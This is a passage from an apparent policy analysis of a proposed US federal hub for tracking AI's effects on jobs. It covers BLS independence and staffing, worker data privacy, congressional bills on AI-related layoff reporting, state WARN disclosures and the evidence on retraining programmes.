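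That reply makes a convincing case for using the data, but a less convincing one for trusting a summary of them. In the medical price project, BLS chose the method and could compare the new data with its own. The hub could move closer to that arrangement by naming the companies behind each finding and reporting when a company stops taking part. Partners may have reasons to object. The Conference Board advises companies to consider whether they can protect trade secrets and customer information before they share anything, and some may take part only if the hub does not name them.

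### Officials already have a view

In November 2025, eight months before the government's list of data partners was online, Sonderling wrote that the greatest workforce challenge from AI would "likely not be job loss". In August 2026, he told Axios that he expected "more augmentation in jobs" and new jobs. The Senate has since confirmed him as labor secretary by 47 votes to 41 (Freking, 2026, *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*). On the US Department of Labor's page about the hub, he describes the hub as the way the department turns President Trump's commitment to workers "from vision into action". A statistical agency would not normally describe its work as carrying out a president's commitment.

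He may well be right about job losses, since the Stanford team found no widespread displacement in its data. Politicians also comment on unemployment every month, and this doesn't usually make people doubt the unemployment rate. Stockton's stated aim is to replace speculation with evidence, and that would include his own department's speculation.

Officials might report only some of the true findings, which is easier than falsifying one. In the Stanford data, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose, while young workers' employment in them fell. A press release could accurately report either finding and omit the other. If the hub announced its main measures before it had the results and committed to reporting all of them every time, outsiders could at least tell when one was missing.

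### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

Giving BLS the whole project would solve some of these problems, but BLS has had a difficult two years. On 1 August 2025, President Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in the middle of a four-year term fixed by law, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025). That day's jobs report had shown a gain of only 73,000 jobs in July. It had also lowered the figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump nominates senior economist as next Bureau of Labor Statistics chief* reports.

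Trump called the report "rigged" but offered no evidence. He first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. Matsumoto, a later nominee, told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The Senate confirmed Matsumoto 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026, and he took office four days later. BLS had spent a year under an acting head.

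There are good reasons to think the figures themselves are still sound. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that BLS later reported job losses in several months. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded the dismissal. Steve Pierson of the American Statistical Association called federal statistics "absolutely still objective and credible" in the Wisconsin Examiner's *Report on strained federal data agencies hits home in Wisconsin*.

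The dismissal could still make a future commissioner more cautious about publishing an unwelcome finding on AI. The administration also disbanded the expert boards that had advised BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data, which removed some outside scrutiny. In June 2026, an executive order made about 8,000 federal employees easier to fire. It does not name BLS, but Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears the administration will extend the change to statistical agencies.

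Sonderling agrees that BLS has a trust problem, though he gives a different reason. He told Axios that a large downward revision after the 2024 election "really hurt the credibility" of the agency, and promised more openness about how it makes revisions.

### Staff and money at BLS

BLS has lost about a fifth of its workforce. The staffing and vacancy figures in the table come from Pierson and colleagues, and the budgets come from the Department of Labor's request to Congress for 2027.

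| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,321 (September 2024) | 1,846 (1 July 2026) |
| Vacant leadership posts, out of 36 | 13 (December 2025) | 12 (1 July 2026) |
| Annual budget | $704.0 million (fiscal 2025) | $708.5 million (fiscal 2026) |

Matsumoto has filled one of the 12 posts since July. The budget rose by 0.6% but lost almost 2% of its value to inflation, and it buys about a fifth less than in 2009. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for a 5.7% cut, to about $668 million. The Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a coalition of data users, asked Congress for at least $754 million. Congress did not approve an 8% cut proposed the year before.

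The agency has started hiring again, mostly for entry-level jobs, so it will take years to replace the experience it lost. It has cut back the sample for consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect data for the October household survey, so for the first time it published no unemployment rate for a month. The survey's response rate fell to a record low of 64% in November.

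In early 2026, the research firm SSRS surveyed more than 500 users of federal statistics, and 93% reported that recent changes had affected their work. More than 70% were concerned about keeping public trust. In August, Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Labor Department, pressed for a hearing on the losses, according to *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026).

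BLS is probably still the most credible place for the hub's analysis, because it has legal protections for confidential records and long experience handling them. Matsumoto has also told senators that he wants to improve how BLS measures the effects of AI and to study alternative data sources. But cleaning and matching files from dozens of companies takes experienced people. Without extra staff, BLS would have to move those people off the surveys that researchers need to check the companies' data.

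### Unions and worker advocates

Searches up to early December 2026 found no statement by a union about the hub or the AI Action Plan. On the department's side, Stockton told FedScoop that "all stakeholders need to be at the table, including labor unions". He did not say whether unions would advise on what to measure, supply data or see results before publication. FedScoop also reported that some experts doubt the administration's claim that the Action Plan puts workers first.

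Unions could add evidence of workers' experience, which the partners' records mostly lack. The hub's mandate covers that experience, but employers and their suppliers hold most of the promised data. A call-centre union, for example, may know that software now sets the pace of calls, or that juniors no longer get the simple calls they used to learn on. Union evidence would also be biased, since members with complaints are more likely to come forward, but its bias would differ from the employers'.

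Worker advocates have said more about BLS. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026) quotes Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, as saying that cuts had "knee-capped" the agency. Shierholz expects whistleblowers to expose any tampering, and thinks Trump's rhetoric and the lack of resources may do more damage in the long run. The prospect of whistleblowers is less reassuring at the hub, where a small team of political appointees and company staff might have no tradition of statistical independence to defend.

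### Workers' privacy

Payroll files contain names, pay and sometimes leave or disciplinary records. AI usage logs can reveal even more, because people paste in contracts, medical details and complaints about their managers. Deleting the user's name does not always make a log anonymous. A worker who asks a chatbot to reword a complaint about the night manager of a town's only hotel has probably identified both themselves and the manager.

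Tables of totals and averages can also reveal information about individuals when a group is small. In this hypothetical example, the hub reports the pay of customer service representatives at firms that use AI in one rural county.

| Age | Workers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 1 | $34,500 |
| 26–34 | 5 | $39,000 |
| 35 and over | 6 | $41,750 |
| All | 12 | $40,000 |

Anyone who knows the county's one young representative can read that person's salary from the table. Suppressing (leaving out) that figure alone is not enough, because readers could calculate it from the others. All 12 workers together earn 12 × $40,000 = $480,000. The two older groups earn 5 × $39,000 = $195,000 and 6 × $41,750 = $250,500. Subtracting both from the total gives the missing $34,500.

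The hub would therefore have to hide the average for another group, such as the 26- to 34-year-olds. A reader could then work out only that six people earn $229,500 in total. Groups of two are unsafe too, because each person can subtract their own pay from the group's total to find the other's.

Added noise protects people without leaving blanks. The hub could change each worker's pay by a random amount, typically about $3,000 up or down, before calculating the averages. The young representative's salary might appear as $36,900, and nobody could tell how far off it was. In a large group the random errors mostly cancel out, so the average for 5,000 workers would typically be wrong by only:

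$3,000 ÷ √5,000 ≈ $42

The hub would need to use the same random amount for a given worker every month. If it drew a new amount each time, someone could average a few years of tables and get close to the worker's real salary.

The Commerce Department's June order allows the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to suppress figures or use broader categories, such as a state instead of a county, but bans them from adding noise. The order does not cover BLS, which is outside the Commerce Department, though it presumably would if Congress approved the proposed merger. Detailed tables from the two Commerce agencies may therefore have more blanks. These would mainly affect small groups, such as young workers in one region and one AI-exposed occupation, whose data might otherwise show an early effect of AI.

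## What would Congress change?

Congress could require the department by law to run the hub and settle some of the questions about confidentiality and methods that the department has left open. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, so the hub still depended on a presidential plan that a later administration could drop.

In GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning review six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They find that the bills mainly aim to improve data and support training. They also question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Two of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require employers to make that attribution. The table compares these two bills with two later proposals.

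| Proposal | Who reports | What | Duty or choice | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE Act, data sharing | AI developers, firms that use AI, other private organisations | Anonymised data on AI adoption and use | Choice | BLS |
| PREPARE Act, layoff notices | Larger employers planning a mass layoff | Whether AI was a substantial factor, and for what share of the job losses | Duty | Workers, state and local governments |
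| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and their business customers | Totals of AI use by task, place and users' age | Choice | BLS |
| Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies, possibly some private companies | Layoffs, hires, unfilled jobs and retraining due to AI | Duty, every quarter | BLS |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | As in the PREPARE Act | As in the PREPARE Act | Choice for data sharing, duty for layoff notices | As in the PREPARE Act |

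### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the labor secretary 90 days to set up the hub, with the same three statistical agencies as partners and nearly the same duties as in the Action Plan. The main addition is that the hub's findings should also inform policy on reducing unemployment. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025. Its other sponsors are Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan and Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall.

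The duty would lapse after four years. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the duty would end in early 2031, about two years into the next president's term.

The hub would get no new money. The secretary could pay for it from existing budgets for training and employment research, including the BLS budget. Taking money from BLS could weaken the surveys that the hub depends on. Companies could also lend staff to the hub, which would add to the conflicts of interest in voluntary data. The bill sets no release calendar for the hub's findings and no rule on who approves them.

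Other parts of the bill authorise a total of $53.5 million over five years, a third of it for employment forecasts. The total averages about $10.7 million a year, or 1.5% of BLS's current budget. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

The department could hire up to 20 experts in AI, data science and related fields without following the usual federal hiring rules. Each could serve two years, with a possible two-year extension. The bill authorises $6 million for this, or $75,000 a year each for 20 people over four years. That is less than half the top salary the bill allows, so the department would have to hire far fewer people or find more money.

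The Census Bureau and BLS would have to add or improve AI questions in five surveys within a year. These include the household survey, which has no AI questions now, and the American Time Use Survey, which could show whether AI saves people time. The questions should cover the type of AI, how often people use it, and which tasks it affects. The agencies would have to consult each other on what counts as AI, which matters more now that some federal forms use "superintelligence" instead of "AI". This part of the bill also provides no new money.

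The Census Bureau would also publish figures on how workers move between jobs in at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. The figures might show, for example, whether customer service representatives were moving into sales or into lower-paid shop work. If the bureau found the project impracticable, it could publish an explanation instead. This is a real possibility because most states' wage records don't include occupation.

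The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement standards, would run a prize competition for benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well AI performs particular tasks. A customer service benchmark might give an AI system 500 billing disputes and compare its answers with those of experienced representatives. Exposure scores based on such tests would depend less on researchers' guesses. The agency would have to guard against two common problems: AI models may have seen the test questions in training, and a test can become too easy within months.

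The data-sharing programme would fill the largest legal gap in the hub's current arrangements. BLS would run it and could use the companies' data only for statistics, under the same confidentiality law that protects its surveys. No agency could use the data for regulatory enforcement or an antitrust case. BLS would have to set uniform definitions, look for selection bias and describe gaps in coverage. It would publish results at least every six months, unless the labor secretary judged that this would harm data collection and sharing. A secretary could presumably use that exception if companies threatened to leave the programme.

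The bill would place one new duty on private employers, which applies to mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, the employer would have to say so in the advance notice, describe the AI, estimate the percentage of the job losses that AI caused, and list any retraining the employer had offered. A good-faith estimate would be enough. The department would have 300 days to define "substantial" and explain how to calculate the percentage.

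### Two other Senate bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers could voluntarily send BLS totals of how people use AI for broad tasks such as writing or coding. The companies could break these totals down by state or city and by users' age. BLS would combine the submissions in a public database without naming the companies.

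Companies would submit data that were at least 91 days old and could not include anything that identified an employer. That protects business secrets, but nobody could match AI use at a particular firm with its payroll. The bill's list also omits users' occupations, so researchers would have to infer them from tasks, which would introduce errors. A proposed working group may be more useful for studying young workers, because it would look for ways to publish federal job data by age and occupation together.

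The Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as endorsers of the bill, along with Erik Brynjolfsson of the Stanford payroll study. The companies' support is easy to understand because they could decline to take part, and federal agencies could not hold that against them. The only sanction is a court order against a company that knowingly misrepresents its data.

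Warner also sponsors the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off, hired or begun to retrain for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many vacated jobs they had decided not to fill. BLS would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. The Labor Department would decide by regulation which private companies must also report.

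Counting unfilled jobs is the bill's best feature, because young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse mainly through weaker hiring. But the bill would count an unfilled job only if someone had held it in the previous quarter. A growing call centre that bought a chatbot and scrapped plans for 50 new posts would have nothing to report. Companies would have to give their industry but not the occupations or ages of the workers affected, so the reports couldn't show whether junior staff had suffered most. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report.

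### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much broader AI law. The draft (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) copies the PREPARE Act's sections on the hub, surveys, data sharing and layoff notices almost word for word. The hub would have the same four-year limit and no new money.

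The hub would also take on a more political task, publishing a report on what the government could do about job disruption, including changes to unemployment insurance and taxes, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Setting out policy options may make it harder for the hub to persuade people that its figures are neutral.

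For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models. It exempts laws on how people use AI, so state rules on AI layoffs would probably stay in force.

### The July hearing

Banks and Hickenlooper made the case for the PREPARE Act on 29 July 2026, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on employment that Banks chairs. Banks argued that existing statistics too often fail to show how tasks are changing and how workers move between jobs. Roll Call reported the testimony of four witnesses:

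- **Carol Rogers**, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples".
- **Liya Palagashvili**, of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wanted to link firms' survey answers to their hiring and wages. She also asked for occupations in employers' wage records and a timely count of new one-person businesses.
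- **Ken Clark**, president of the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, saw the greatest long-term risk in the loss of the career steps through which people gain experience.
- **Justin Heck**, of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skills, warned that automating the demanding parts of a job could leave firms without future supervisors.

Palagashvili's first proposal would do the most to separate AI's effects from other causes, but the PREPARE Act does not require that link. The bill only partly covers the second proposal, by allowing small trials with states that collect job titles. Roll Call reports no specific data proposal from Clark or Heck, but the bill's figures on moves between occupations could help test their concerns. For example, if fewer call-centre representatives became team leaders after their centres adopted AI, that would support Heck's warning.

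### What employers have answered in New York

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means one that affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workplace. The employer must notify the workers or their union, as well as the state and local governments. The PREPARE Act would not require employers to send a copy of the notice to the Labor Department, so the hub would have to gather the AI statements from the states.

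WARN notices miss many job losses. A call centre that dismissed 60 of its 300 staff would not have to file one, because 60 is only a fifth of the workforce. A centre that shrank by not replacing people who left would not have to file one either.

New York's own version of the law requires 90 days' notice and has lower thresholds. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers about AI's part in layoffs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports. The state added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to its form, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

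In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The National Law Review suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies were not reporting it.

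The Census Bureau's business survey offers a rough check. In early 2026, 2.0% of firms told the bureau that AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months. If the New York companies were no more likely than the average firm to have cut jobs because of AI, about three of the 160 should have ticked the box. The chance that none would is:

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 4%

Companies conducting mass layoffs are probably more likely than average to have cut jobs because of AI, so some underreporting seems likely. But the comparison is rough, because the survey covers mostly small firms and asks a different question.

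Employers blame AI more readily in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 announced US job cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. That is 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The public figure may be too high, because companies can impress investors by presenting cuts as part of an AI strategy, and some announcements describe automation that is only planned.

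Uncertainty about the rules may also explain New York's blank boxes. The employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the checkbox as mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. But Michael Goldfarb, also an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers still need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

New York's legislature took a broader approach in June 2026, passing a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effect on hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

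Two other states will soon provide more evidence. A Connecticut law covering AI in layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California's version, signed on 30 September, starts in July 2027 and requires the state to publish quarterly summaries. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged. The PREPARE Act's layoff rule would not apply until a year after enactment, so Congress could learn from California's results before any federal notices were due.

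### Burden, blame and candour

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that the public can't wait for companies to volunteer bad news. Introducing the Clarity Act, Hawley said that AI was already replacing workers and that people needed "an accurate understanding" of its effects (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat who leads the House version, accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

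Horsford's accusation also points to a weakness in the bill. If companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a compulsory count will include those false explanations, because the bill couldn't ensure that companies answer accurately.

The case for voluntary reporting is that a company may tell a statistical agency in confidence what it would never put in a public filing. The contrast between the Census Bureau's 2.0% and New York's zero fits that argument, though it is weak evidence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supports "secure, voluntary sharing" of combined, anonymised data in a statement published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). But a company whose AI programme has eliminated many jobs can choose not to report.

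Public reporting could also hurt companies that are honest about AI layoffs. If one insurer reports 200 AI layoffs and a rival describes similar cuts as restructuring, only the first is likely to attract angry headlines. The Clarity Act provides confidential treatment for private companies but not for listed ones.

The reporting burden on employers depends on what they are asked. A large employer already knows how many people it has dismissed, and the Clarity Act would let BLS collect the reports through an existing survey. Deciding why each person was dismissed is much harder. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports that experts warn vague corporate language and unclear definitions could complicate enforcement.

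Even a careful, honest employer may have no single right answer to how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a call centre with 500 representatives loses a client that accounts for 20% of its calls and introduces a chatbot that can handle 25% of any client's calls. It now needs 500 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 300 representatives, so it lays off 200.

| Invented calculation | Jobs lost to the client's departure | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share |
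|---|---|---|---|
| Count the lost client first | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Count the chatbot first | 75 | 125 | 63% |

Both calculations are correct, and the PREPARE Act would accept either as a good-faith estimate. Unless the department's guidance specified one method, the hub could not meaningfully add up the percentages.

Congress would do better to make employers report facts than reasons. An employer can state when it began using AI for customer service and how many representatives it employed in each quarter, and an auditor can check both. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect by comparing employers. None of the four proposals expressly requires both facts, but the Clarity Act comes closest because the department could add other information to the quarterly reports.

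### Where the bills stand

Searches up to early December 2026 found no committee or floor vote on any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Introduced | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | December 2025 | Discussed at the July 2026 subcommittee hearing |
| Clarity Act (S. 3108 and H.R. 9352) | Senate, November 2025; House, June 2026 | Pending in both chambers |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | April 2026 | In the Senate labour committee, with no House version by mid-2026 |
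| Great American AI Act | Released as a draft in June 2026 | No formal introduction found |

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft almost immediately, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought it unlikely to leave committee. The draft's workforce sections could still move separately, since most already exist as a Senate bill.

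The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Banks will no longer chair the subcommittee that held the July hearing, and House Democrats will be able to hold the hearing Bobby Scott requested on BLS's staff losses.

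The new majority may want more than data. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Unions in California and New York have backed compulsory reporting by employers, which could make such reporting more attractive to Democrats in Washington.

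President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The PREPARE Act would probably be the easiest to enact, because it has a Republican lead sponsor and would write the administration's project into law. Democrats could add provisions to a new version of the bill that the current one lacks, such as a separate budget for the hub, fixed release dates and career staff in charge of the findings.

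## How could the findings guide training and planning?

The hub's findings could help officials, colleges and employers decide which training to offer and to whom. But the hub controls no training money, and the organisations that do can take months to act. The benefit also depends on how well the training works, and on average training raises earnings only modestly.

### From a finding to a decision

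Suppose the hub reports that ads for entry-level customer service jobs in one metropolitan area have fallen 30% over six months, while ads for experienced representatives have held steady. It is unknown whether the hub will publish regional figures. Most of the public money for a response would come through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal job training law. In the table, the department's time comes from a 2026 grant round, and the other times are rough estimates.

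| Who could act | What they control | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department | Competitive grants, guidance to states, waivers of some WIOA rules | About four months from offer to award |
| Governor and state workforce board | A reserve of up to 15% of the state's WIOA money, help after layoffs, the list of approved training providers | Weeks to months |
| Local workforce board | Training places, the local list of in-demand occupations | Weeks, if a suitable course exists |
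| Community college | Courses and admissions | Up to a year or more for a new course |
| Employers | Hiring, staff training, apprenticeships | Days, if they choose to |

The local board could act first by asking the area's call centres whether they had cut hiring. If they had, it could steer trainees towards other work. If AI had changed the job without eliminating it, the board could help employers retrain their current staff. Federal law caps spending on such retraining at 20% of a board's money for adults and laid-off workers, but in the Talent Strategy the US Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education encourage more of it, with waivers of the cap where needed.

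It would be harder to help people who can't get a first job. A mass layoff triggers an established response. In Arizona, for example, state and local staff meet the employer and workers' representatives to discuss unemployment insurance, job search help and training, according to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Clarification Rapid Response Policy Section 900* (2026). A fall in hiring doesn't trigger this response, because nobody has lost a job. A 22-year-old who can't get hired at a call centre is generally not a "dislocated worker", the legal category for people who lose jobs through layoffs or closures. WIOA's adult programme might help, but it gives priority to people who have low incomes or receive public benefits.

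The AI Action Plan's rapid retraining measures have the same gap. In June 2026, the department offered about $50 million in Rapid Reskill grants under rules set out in *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 15-25*. Applications closed on 3 August, and on 20 October the department awarded $95.5 million to 20 projects in 17 states. Grants of this type usually follow a mass layoff, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the new ones do not require one. They still serve dislocated workers, and they favour manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction. A laid-off representative might retrain as a welder, but the 22-year-old would probably not qualify.

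The Talent Strategy also promised guidance on using layoff-response money to train workers before they lose their jobs. A state could then act on an early warning from the hub, though the training would again help only people who already have jobs.

A college could open a new course, but its students might not get federal help at first. Workforce Pell Grants, which Congress created in 2025, pay only for short courses that governors approve and that the college has offered for at least a year. The Economic Development Administration's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $25 Million Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate pilot programme that funds AI training in industries that matter to regional economies.

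If the trend took six months to become clear, a new grant took four months and the course took six, the first trainees would finish about 16 months after the advertisements began to fall. A board that used existing money and courses could avoid the four-month wait for a grant.

### Literacy, apprenticeships and the National Science Foundation

The department has linked the hub to several of its existing programmes, including the AI Literacy Framework. States and local boards can spend WIOA money, including the governor's reserve, on AI literacy, according to PSHRA's *DOL Issues Guidance Urging States to Use Grants for AI Training*. The Job's *Reassurance on AI* reports that reactions to the framework were mostly positive, but that critics found it too general and too enthusiastic about AI, with little on worker protections. The hub could make the framework more specific by showing, for example,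 whether employers want representatives who can write prompts or spot a chatbot's mistakes.

The department is also adding AI skills to Registered Apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with training. It announced $145 million to expand apprenticeships in January 2026 and aims for more than one million active apprentices, according to MeriTalk's *Labor Department Moves to Embed AI Skills in Apprenticeships Nationwide*. An apprenticeship would give a young person shut out of call centres a job as well as training. But it requires an employer who wants to hire a beginner, and the hub's data might show that fewer employers do.

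Under their April 2026 agreement, the U.S. Department of Labor and the National Science Foundation (NSF) will work together on AI skills, support workers through job changes, and "conduct research on how AI is transforming labor markets, job requirements, and economic outcomes", according to the department's *US Department of Labor, National Science Foundation announce collaborative efforts*. The research overlaps heavily with the hub's mandate, but the announcement doesn't include whether the hub will carry it out or how the agencies will pay for it.

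The NSF has separately offered up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territorial coordination centres. The department has promised to link these centres to the hub, so they could pass its findings on to small employers that are unlikely to read a federal report, although neither agency has described a plan for this.

### Does federally funded retraining raise earnings?

The most reliable studies assign training places by lottery, so people who get an offer differ only by chance from those who don't. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, from August 2026, combines 56 such US studies. On average, being offered a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovers more than half its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly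 break even overall. The news site Work Shift gives slightly lower averages from the full report, about two points and $800 a year.

At $13,000 per person, the October Rapid Reskill awards would train about 7,300 people. Anthropic concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short in a large disruption. It has an interest in this debate because it sells AI, but this conclusion is inconvenient for an AI company. Most participants in the studies were young or low-income jobseekers training for jobs such as nursing aide or welder, so the averages may not apply to experienced office workers.

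A few sector programmes, which train people for one industry with its employers' help, have raised participants' pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. They screen applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and track local demand for skills. The hub could help track that demand, but it could do little about the relationships with employers, which can take years to build. Attempts to copy the best programmes have often failed.

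*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches workers in 108,215 periods of WIOA training between 2012 and 2023 with similar workers who received only job search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who pursued more general skills.

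The $1,470 a quarter comes to almost $5,900 a year, about six times the lottery estimate. Much of the difference is probably due to who is in the sample. Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in every quarter they observed, which leaves out trainees who found no work. The lottery studies average over everyone offered a place, including people who never started the course. Caseworkers also decide who enters WIOA training and may pick those most likely to do well.

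Higher earnings after retraining don't necessarily mean safer jobs. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed more than 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and found that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. Their wages may have recovered partly because people tend to enter these programmes when their earnings are unusually low.

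Trade Adjustment Assistance combines retraining with longer unemployment benefits for people who lose jobs to foreign trade, and is the closest precedent for helping those who lose jobs to AI. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose cases went almost at random to stricter or more lenient investigators. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though their annual advantage had disappeared by the end. But the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). An AI version would also face the problem of determining who had lost a job to AI.

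### Planning for several futures

An example of a forecast is "There is a 60% chance that this region will have between 8,000 and 10,000 customer service jobs in 2028." Forecasters who make many such statements can check how often they were right. A scenario only has to be plausible, and serious enough that an agency would regret not preparing for it.

The department has published no scenarios for the hub, so the three below are illustrations, not its plans.

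| Illustrative scenario | Indicators that would signal it | Policy it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | AI adoption rises, but hiring and pay in exposed occupations keep pace with other work | AI training for current staff, updated courses |
| Concentrated entry-level loss | Advertisements and hiring for beginners fall for several quarters at firms that adopt AI, while experienced workers keep their jobs | Apprenticeships, subsidies for first jobs, training open to people who were never laid off |
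| Broad displacement | Layoffs and unemployment claims rise across ages and many exposed occupations, and people stay out of work longer | Stronger unemployment insurance, wage support, help to change occupation |

The Stanford payroll data most resemble the entry-level scenario, though researchers dispute how much of the pattern AI caused. A recession alone could produce the signs of broad displacement, so planners would need to compare occupations exposed to AI with others before choosing a response.

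A local board could use the scenarios to test its budget. Suppose 1,000 people in its area start entry-level customer service jobs in a normal year. The table assumes that everyone who misses out on such a job, or loses one, needs a training place costing $13,000.

| Illustrative scenario | Beginners hired | Experienced staff laid off | People who need training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 950 | 0 | 50 | $0.65 million |
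| Concentrated entry-level loss | 500 | 0 | 500 | $6.5 million |
| Broad displacement | 200 | 2,000 | 2,800 | $36.4 million |

The largest Rapid Reskill grant available was $8 million. That would cover the entry-level scenario, if the rules allowed it, but less than a quarter of the cost of broad displacement.

Money might not be the main obstacle, either. The policy researcher Rachel Lipson argues, in a paper that Work Shift describes, that training can't make up for a fall in the number of entry-level jobs. Lipson wants policymakers to find out whether young people lack skills, can't find the right employer, face too few vacancies, or cost firms more than a beginner's work is worth. Only the lack of skills is mainly a training problem. Subsidies can help with the cost. France more than doubled its number of apprentices, to one million, in five years, partly by paying employers. But a government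 may end up paying for training that firms would have provided anyway.

Retraining looks least effective if AI displaces workers broadly. Hyman and colleagues found that most of the gains from retraining came in recent years, when employers were short of workers, though an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes work better in weak labour markets. According to Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and job matching might not restore full employment, and governments would have to consider how fast to let AI spread. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends higher unemployment benefits and several kinds of retraining, since nobody knows which will work.

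Some measures, such as closer ties between colleges and employers, would be useful in all three scenarios. Lipson argues for starting on these now because, if the shock proves small, the government will have "spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway".

### Forecasts in the House draft

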